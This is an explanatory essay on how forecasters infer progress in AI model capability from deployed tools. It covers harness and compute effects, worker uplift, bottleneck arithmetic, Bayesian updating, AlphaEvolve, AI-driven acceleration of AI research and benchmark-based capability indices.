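# Inferring AI capability progress from performance gains in deployed tools

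## What a better tool can reveal about the model inside it

Forecasters estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems are becoming more capable partly from the performance of tools that people already use at work, such as coding and research assistants. When one of these tools starts to produce better results, the cause may be a more capable model, better software around the model, more computing used on each task, users who have learned to work with the tool, or a change in the jobs they give it. To learn about the model, forecasters have to separate these causes, which they can rarely do cleanly with the records they have.

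If a programmer's coding assistant finished 50% of her jobs last year and finishes 65% now, she saves more time whatever the cause. A forecaster needs to know the cause, because knowing that the model improved helps predict what next year's models will do, while knowing that one programmer got better at writing instructions hardly helps.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an assistant that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Claude Code usually works for less than a minute before it stops, but the length that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each model release. Anthropic suspects that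 experienced users had come to trust the tool and set it harder tasks, and that the product had also improved, but it "can't measure these changes in isolation". After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. Neither the rise nor the later decline is enough to show that the models' capability changed.

Anthropic's staff are probably a steadier group of users. Among them, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That looks more like the effect of a better model, although the staff's skill and the product could also have changed.

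### The parts of a tool and what surrounds it

The model is the trained network. A deployed tool is the model plus the software, computing budget and interface through which people use it. Underlying capability is what the model can do across tasks when people use it well. Researchers have to infer this capability from outputs, and every output comes through some tool, even if that tool is only a program that sends a question and prints the answer.

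The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. Under the definition in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a harness calls a fixed model repeatedly, carries information from one call to the next, and bases later queries on earlier answers. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Model*, a harness for programming gives the model tools for searching, editing and testing files, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can see. It may also keep a list of steps, hand parts of the job to separate copies of the model, and supply written procedures for recurring work such as debugging.

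These choices matter a good deal. Hu and colleagues found a gap of 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harness for a single model on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The gap between Claude models in a single harness was 22.8 points.

Test-time compute, the computing a model uses when answering rather than during training, often changes along with the harness. When Hu and colleagues ran the Chinese model Qwen3-Max on a harder set of bug reports, a simple harness fed it about 370,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task and a more elaborate one about 1.07 million, and the elaborate harness solved roughly 6 points more. Some of that difference may come from better software and some from the extra tokens. But with the newer Qwen3.5-Plus, the elaborate harness used fewer tokens than the simple one. AI companies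 also tune both the harness and test-time compute for their own models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, attributes a lead of 2 to 4 points in vendors' reported scores to prompts, selection among candidate answers and computing, rather than to the models.

The interface determines how people and the model share the work. By default, Claude Code requires approval before every action. Anthropic found that new users turn this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. A tool that waits less for approval can get more done in the same time, even if the model hasn't changed.

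Results also depend on who uses the tool and what they use it for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. A model made these judgements from transcripts, counting success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Over the same period, bug-fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. Price and adoption also affect the mix of work and users, since a cheaper tool attracts jobs that were not worth doing before and a popular one attracts beginners.

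### From training to a firm's output

A company trains a model, builds a tool around it, and sells the tool to workers, whose work contributes to their firm's output. An observer can see something different at each of these steps.

The chain starts with computing, data and money. Outsiders can estimate some of these inputs, though AI companies keep many secret. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the inputs are not enough to determine how capable the resulting model is. Evidence about the model itself comes from test scores, which forecasters combine into measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or convert into a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete. Logs of sessions, interruptions and accepted work provide evidence about the tool.

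At the worker, the usual measure is uplift: how many times faster or more productive people are with a tool than without it, so that 1x means no effect. The definition leaves open which tasks to count. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. METR gives the two time-based measures as ratios:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that the pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks would take with it.
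- Uplift on new tasks is the time that today's tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.

These measures can differ widely, as in this invented example. A researcher works 40 hours a week. A repair takes her 4 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and a dashboard for displaying her data takes 10 hours by hand and 1 with AI. Before AI, she made ten repairs a week and no dashboards. Now she makes fifteen repairs and ten dashboards. Her uplift on old tasks is 2x, because the ten repairs that took 40 hours by hand would take 20 with AI. Her uplift on new tasks is 4x, because the work she now does in 40 hours would have taken 160 by hand. But she never thought a dashboard was worth 10 hours of her time, so the value of her work has not quadrupled. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two.

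People's own estimates show a similar gap. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median reported gain of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question. METR warns that both the speed and value estimates may be too high.

A worker's output can also grow by more than its value to the firm. METR (2026) calculates how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. In the simplest economic model (Cobb-Douglas), value is code output multiplied by all other output, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code were 0.3, a figure chosen here only for illustration, and the researcher's thinking, writing and experiments stayed the same, value would rise by a factor of 8^0.3, or about 1.9.

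Delays add to this. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in common products and when it affects society. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so AI may go through these stages much faster, but a forecaster who looks only at effects on society will still see a new capability late.

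### Direct impact and signal

A tool's direct impact is how it changes its users' current output. Its signal is what an observer can infer from its performance about the pace and direction of future capability. A tool can have a large direct impact but provide little signal, or the reverse.

A tool might now finish 5% of the week-long software projects that a firm gave it last year, when it could finish none of them. Its direct impact would still be close to zero, since no manager would rely on it. But the improvement would be a considerable sign of progress in AI capability, because the tool could now do some important work that it couldn't do before.

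Conversely, a tool can improve a lot while the model inside it stays the same. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.488 across a set of reasoning tasks when given the questions directly. Harnesses built by another AI system added 0.275 on average. With the best of them, GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on every benchmark. A business using GPT-5.4-mini for questions like these would notice a large improvement. But the model did not change, so the improvement is not evidence that new models are arriving faster. At most, it shows that people had underestimated what this model could do.

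Confusing the two quantities can spoil a forecast. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accuses the economist Daron Acemoglu of this. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He used a finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks (weighted by wages), and a separate study of computer vision, which found that automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the tasks such systems could take over. He applied that 23% to the 20% and assumed cost savings of about 15% on the remaining tasks. Erdil thinks this method is reasonable if the technology is just better versions of existing language models. He rejects it as a ten-year forecast because he expects later systems to do many tasks that the models of the time could not do at all. He does accept extrapolating the rate of progress on tasks where AI already has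 some minimal competence.

### Why the same gain can have different causes

Attribution means dividing an observed gain among its causes. The example of the programmer from the beginning shows why this is difficult. Suppose that half of her jobs last year were easy and half were hard, and that her assistant finished 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 50%. A better model that finishes 90% of the easy jobs and 40% of the hard ones would raise her overall rate to 65% this year. The old model would also reach 65% if three-quarters of her jobs were now easy. And if she responded to the better model by giving it four hard jobs for every easy one, her overall rate would stay at 50% despite the improvement.

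This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks or people in the data are not a fixed or random sample. It can also affect experiments. METR (2026) began a trial in August 2025 in which experienced developers listed their upcoming tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

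Attributing a tool's gains to its model isn't simple even on a fixed set of tasks, because the parts of the tool interact. The following SWE-bench Verified scores, for two harnesses and two generations of Claude, come from leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues compiled.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (simple) | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| OpenHands (elaborate) | 66.4% | 70.4% |

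A team that moved from the weakest combination to the strongest would gain 17.6 points. If it changed the model first, the model would bring 12.1 points and the harness 5.5, or 31% of the total. If it changed the harness first, the harness would bring 13.6 points, or 77%. Both calculations are correct. An analyst can average them, but the average is a convention and not a measurement. (Different teams may also have submitted these results under different settings, so the figures are rougher than they look.)

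### Why forecasters use this evidence anyway

Test scores avoid some of these problems but become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Test questions also leak into training data. The RAND report recommends tracking performance on real tasks over time and comparing several imperfect signals.

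Another difficulty is that the strongest models may not be public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic that drew on three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier estimate had put Anthropic's pace of progress since October 2025 at 1.7 times the previous pace, and METR's estimate with the unreleased models was 1.9 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the estimates is well within the margin of error. Still, the newest evidence about the pace came from models that no customer had used, and outsiders could learn of it only because Anthropic gave METR access.

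Finally, most people want to know about real work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that knowing how long a person and an AI together need for a task would be very useful for forecasting. It says it was needed because there are hardly any good data on such teams. The existing data come from studies that hold different things fixed.

| Evidence | Held fixed | Free to vary |
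|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tasks and scoring | Model; often also harness and test-time compute |
| Harness experiments | Model and tasks | Harness, and often test-time compute with it |
| Randomised trials at work | Workers and their list of tasks | Permission to use AI |
| Usage records | The product's name, and little else | Model, harness, users and tasks |
| Surveys | Wording of the questions | All of these, and respondents' guesses about work without AI |
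| AI companies' internal records | The company | Models, tools, staff and projects |

According to METR, benchmarks are easy to repeat but may overstate what models do in practice, while usage records are large and cheap but suffer from selection effects. Surveys are also cheap and can reach people inside AI companies, but they rely on self-reports, and developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Randomised trials come closest to isolating what a tool does for its users. They may also become more expensive as the tools improve, because people have to do the comparison tasks without AI, which takes more and more extra effort.

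## Why a tool's direct impact and its value as a signal differ

Even a perfect workplace trial would measure only how much a tool speeds up its users now. To infer from that figure how much the model has improved, a forecaster has to know how changes in the model affect speed on the whole job, because a large improvement can have little effect and a small one can have a large effect.

### Work the tool doesn't touch

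Suppose a tool helps with a share p of someone's working time and makes that part s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time spent on work the tool doesn't speed up, and p/s is the time the rest of the work takes with the tool. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine.

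If a tool covers 30% of a person's work and does it 10 times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37x. A successor that does the same 30% 100 times faster raises the total only to 1.42x, and even an instantaneous tool could not raise it past 1.43x. Someone who watched only the person's output would conclude that little had changed, although the successor is ten times faster than the first tool.

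Increasing the share of work that the tool speeds up has a bigger effect. A tool that makes 60% of the work 10 times faster makes the whole job 2.17 times faster. So a jump in users' output may mean that the tool can now help with a new kind of work. That could require a better model, or only permission to read the company's files.

The formula also assumes the tool creates no extra work. If the worker spends a tenth of her old working time checking the tool's output, the 1.37x falls to 1.20x. Software firms also can't release code faster than they can review and test it, so a programmer's gain may never reach customers.

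### Reliability over many steps

Long jobs can have the opposite effect. If a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power. The table gives that chance for tools with different success rates per step, and the length of job each would finish 50% or 80% of the time.

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step job | Length finished 50% of the time | Length finished 80% of the time |
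|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 97% | 74% | 23 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps | 22 steps |

A manager might give a tool ten-step jobs only if it can finish at least 70% of them. If the tool gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would finish about 35% of the jobs, so she wouldn't use it. At 97% per step, it would finish about 74%, so she would give it all of them. Her use of the tool would jump, while its score on a test of single steps would rise by 7 percentage points. Whether that is a small gain depends on the measure, since the tool would also make 70% fewer mistakes.

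The last two columns are like METR's time horizon, but measured in steps instead of hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that a horizon measured at 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. He has a good point about direct impact. In this example, a tool that finishes half of its 69-step jobs reaches 99% success only on single-step jobs, and many businesses need 99%. The threshold matters less for judging the pace of progress, because as mistakes become rarer, every horizon in the example lengthens by about the same factor. That would no longer be true if the remaining mistakes came mostly from a few kinds of step that newer models handle no better than older ones. Marcus notes that there are no data at 95% or 99% success to check this.

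Better software can produce the same leap with no change in the model. Suppose the model gets 90% of steps right, and the harness adds a test that catches every mistake and allows one more attempt. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, reliability per step rises to 99%, and success on the ten-step job rises from 35% to 90%.

Real tests miss some mistakes, and many kinds of work have no tests, so a tool's success on checkable work is a poor guide to its success on other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify at around 20 times the horizon on METR's own tasks. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected only about 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it thinks the horizon is a half or a third as long as on METR's tasks.

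### When an observation counts as evidence

A result tells a forecaster about the pace of progress only if fast and slow progress would produce it with different probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if progress is fast ÷ probability if it is slow)

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and then a firm's coding tool starts to finish week-long projects. If this had a 60% chance of happening under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress, the probability of fast progress rises to about 67%. But if the vendor was about to release a much better harness anyway, the chance might have been 60% under slow progress too. The probability of fast progress would then stay at 50%, however much time the tool saves the firm.

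The same rule applies if the tool still can't finish the projects. The forecaster compares the 40% chance of that result under fast progress with the 70% chance otherwise, and her probability of fast progress falls to 36%. Redwood reasoned this way in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). It had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and when it didn't see that progress, it lowered its probability of early automation of AI research. That year's results also gave some reason to trust METR's time-horizon trend, which pointed the other way, but Redwood gave that less weight.

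Bottlenecks make direct impact weak evidence in this sense. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the tool that covers 30% of the work makes that part 10 or 100 times faster. The total speed-up would be 1.37x in the first case and 1.42x in the second. She runs a trial with a standard error of 0.1 and measures exactly 1.42x. With normally distributed errors, that result is only about 1.15 times as likely if the tool is 100 times faster as if it is 10 times faster, so even odds move to roughly 53 to 47 in favor of 100. Timing the tool on the tasks it covers would answer her question with far less effort.

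How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, used METR's investigation to estimate that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

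A result counts against a model if a rival model predicted it better. Being improbable under the model isn't enough, because every detailed outcome is improbable. Suppose the group had given a 10% chance to a rival model that put the probability of the result at 40%, ten times as high as their own model did. The result would then have raised the odds for the rival from 1:9 to 10:9, slightly better than even.

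Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings changed his views only slightly because he had already expected them. He adds that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier. That claim is too strong, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 4% chance will still see one in 25 of them happen, and should then update a good deal. It is also unclear how much outsiders should trust the result, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

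### AlphaEvolve, a modest saving with a larger meaning

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announced a tool that searches for better algorithms. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the higher-scoring programs so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations.

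Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small routine that performs one basic operation. This one multiplies matrices for training Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the 23% is an average gain over expert-designed rules.

The bottleneck formula shows why making the kernel run 1.23 times as fast cut total time by only 1%. The kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only that 5%. The kernel was also a deliberate choice. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat, for *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact.

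At Google's size, small percentages are worth a lot of money. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which schedules jobs in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide. But the 1% saving adds very little to the pace of AI progress. If a company's training computing grew fourfold each year (a figure chosen for illustration), a one-off saving of 1% would equal less than three days of growth.

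VentureBeat nevertheless thought that AlphaEvolve's improvement of its own underlying systems was perhaps its most impressive result. This view has some merit, but the evidence for it comes from other figures. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. It also tried the tool on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. In about 75% of cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, and in 20% it found a better one. A model that could only repeat its training data would rarely find better solutions, so the 20% is some evidence against the view that language models can do no more than that. The 1% saving is much weaker evidence, since patient engineers might have achieved it with older methods.

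It is less clear how much of this credit belongs to the model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Perhaps the search software accounts for much of the performance and many models would work, or perhaps the models available to CodeEvolve's developers some months later were good enough. A comparison with published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

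People also contributed to the results. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months learning to state their problems so that AlphaEvolve reached valid solutions. The scheduling program had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it, so it reflects the models of early 2024 or before and is weak evidence about the pace of progress in 2025.

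Later work is consistent with reading AlphaEvolve as an early sign. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's kernel-writing tool made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours. Meta's kernels and the code they replaced were different from Google's, so comparing the two companies' figures doesn't give a rate of progress, but Meta's results do show that the method works at a second company. However, both tools depend on automatic scoring, and much of AI research can't be scored quickly and reliably.

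### Tools that speed up their own successors

When a tool speeds up the work of AI researchers, rather than that of accountants, for example, its direct impact becomes one of the causes of future AI capability. The tool's impact and its value as a signal are then no longer fully distinct, and a forecaster has to estimate how much a given gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress.

It raises it by less than the uplift itself, because researchers also need computing to test their ideas. A simple model treats the two as equally important:

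pace = labour^0.5 × computing^0.5

Both inputs, labour and computing, are measured against their earlier levels. If computing stays the same, a pace of 1.7x requires a labour uplift of 1.7², or about 2.9x, and a pace of 2x requires 4x. This is why Lifland and colleagues call a 1.7x pace a much bigger deal than a 1.7x gain in employee productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labour uplift as serial acceleration, meaning how much faster employees would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to do as well without AI as it does with it. Multiplying the staff by the same number would help much less, because large teams have to coordinate and some work can't be split up. Redwood also warns that the share of code AI writes is hard to convert into serial acceleration.

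Redwood gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45. It also assumes that only two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, with the rest coming from larger training runs that faster researchers don't affect. With these assumptions, 4x labour raises the pace of algorithmic progress to about 2.15x and overall progress to about 1.75x. Redwood is unsure of the exponent and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Solving its model for the uplift gives very different answers:

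| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed for 1.7x overall pace | Uplift needed for 2x overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 3.7x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 10.9x | 21x |

Anthropic's estimate lies outside this range. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a productivity uplift of 4x and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40x. In Redwood's model, this would mean an exponent of about 0.25. Redwood suspects that the 4x came from a loose survey question and did not measure serial acceleration. Its low-confidence guess for serial acceleration was 1.55x.

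The answer changes more if labour and computing substitute poorly for each other. In the models above, more labour always raises the pace, though by less and less. With poor substitution the pace has a ceiling, because researchers eventually have nothing to do but wait for experiments. A simple version uses the bottleneck formula with p = 0.5 and s as the labour uplift. A pace of 1.7x then requires 5.7x labour, and no amount of labour gets the pace to 2x. We can't tell from small uplifts which model is right, because 10% more labour raises the pace by just under 5% in both. Redwood favours the model without a ceiling, at least for increases of less than 30 times.

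So far this section has held computing for experiments constant, but real companies have little reason to do so. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that faster researchers make computing more valuable, so a company should buy more of it as uplift grows. In the equal-weight model, 1.7x labour and 1.7x computing give a pace of 1.7x, which would require an uplift of 2.9x if computing stayed constant. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra computing brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. One could reply that AI caused the company to buy the extra computing, in which case the dispute is partly about what to count as an effect of AI. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because a company can run short of money or chips while its tools keep improving.

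Diminishing returns push the required uplift back up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, estimates that doubling overall progress initially takes 4–9x as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to supply increasing uplift to keep the pace at 2x. Cotra thinks the required uplift may be about 10x after several months, though this estimate is very uncertain.

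Even with feedback, a high uplift may matter more as a signal than as a cause. Redwood said that if it came to believe in a true 4x uplift at Anthropic, its median forecast for an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, would drop from 4 years away to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI systems were already more advanced than Redwood had believed, and only a little from expecting them to improve faster afterward.

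### Extrapolation and first principles

All of these methods assume that present tools provide evidence about later ones. Erdil's criticism of Acemoglu is part of a wider argument that they provide little evidence about tools more than a few years away, because most of the economic gains will come from new kinds of task.

His case rests on a series of failed predictions. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which systems learn from examples, soon proved them wrong. Economists then described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This fit the systems of the time, but not the later ones that wrote text and drew pictures. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics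 or question answering.

For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil would start from the human brain, which runs on roughly 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over 30 years. By 2025, AI companies could match both figures and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. They lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found that algorithm using at most 10^45 operations, a bound Erdil takes from physics. He supposes that the computing needed to find an equivalent could lie anywhere between the total used so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30, and 10^45, with every tenfold step equally likely. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Counting from 10^30, that covers three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding an equivalent by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly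 higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The argument shows that human-level AI is physically possible with affordable computing, but it is much weaker evidence of when that will happen. If the upper bound were 10^36 instead of 10^45, the same calculation would give 50% before any discount. A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave his own median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Since he lists the failures of only one method, readers can't tell whether first-principles forecasts have done better overall.

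Forecasters who extrapolate can also reply that Erdil's examples extrapolate from the wrong measure. A list of tasks that AI can and can't do shows no progress on a task until AI can do it. In the ten-step job, raising reliability per step from 50% to 70% lifts success only from 0.1% to 3%, and most observers would say the tool can't do the job at either point. A forecaster who measured single steps would have seen that the tool was getting closer. This helps only where someone can find a measure that improves early, and Erdil says good benchmarks for robotics and much remote work did not exist in 2025.

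By late 2026, the tasks on which Erdil accepts extrapolation include a good deal of software engineering and parts of AI research, so his own rule favours the extrapolators on those tasks. But their recent record also gives him some support. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. Eleven months later, the group inferred from METR's investigation a speed-up larger than almost any its model had predicted.

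## Estimating capability from test scores

A single benchmark can't show AI progress over many years, because it is too hard for early models and saturates soon after later ones begin to solve it. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores wouldn't show which was better. WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, wouldn't separate the much later o1 and o3 either, because both would come close to full marks. Researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, or by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, as METR's time horizon does.

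### One scale for many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

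Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. A model whose capability is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and a 10-point gain in capability would raise its score to 50%. A model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty already scores 98.2%, and the same gain would raise its score only to 99.8%. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide that improvement.

Researchers observe only the scores, so they must estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works because the tests overlap. A model that has taken both an easy and a hard benchmark links the models that took only the easy one to those that took only the hard one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left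 out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method didn't force the trend to be a straight line.

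The public ECI is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. This converts 0.55 units a year to roughly 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. Later results are similar. Epoch puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap between them is not good evidence of a recent speed-up.

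### The speed-up of 2024

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is stronger. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, estimated from the data where they meet, and found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterward, 1.95 times as much.

Ho and colleagues also tested this method on simulated data. It usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in, on average, 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. By Bayes' rule, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a forecaster's probability of one from 50% to only about 72%. The measured acceleration of 1.95x was also just below the 2x threshold they had set.

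Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It used the curves to predict later results, then added one more result to the early part and repeated the process. A curve that merely follows past ups and downs predicts later results badly. Epoch judged the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

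For three of the series, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it sped up.

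WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch suggests that AI companies have not trained for such conditions. The scores also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration.

If Epoch's first explanation is right, the speed-up is narrower than the ECI implies. The three series that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Companies can therefore improve models on these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. These series are good evidence for forecasting progress in coding, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

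The break in 2024 coincided with reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. These are enough to explain it, so the break also does not show that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

### Training compute and software

A forecaster also wants to know how much of the trend depends on larger training runs, because companies may run short of money or chips. Ho and colleagues separate training compute from everything else with a simple equation:

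C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability extra training compute adds, and b is the remainder, which they treat as algorithm quality. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, so that algorithms can't explain the differences within a family. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average k was 0.168, so doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

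With k fixed, they could calculate b for each model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better software alone would have produced slightly more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55. To match last year's capability, a company would need only about a sixth of last year's compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The other 0.25 units a year would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

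The result depends heavily on the choice of family.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed for the same capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

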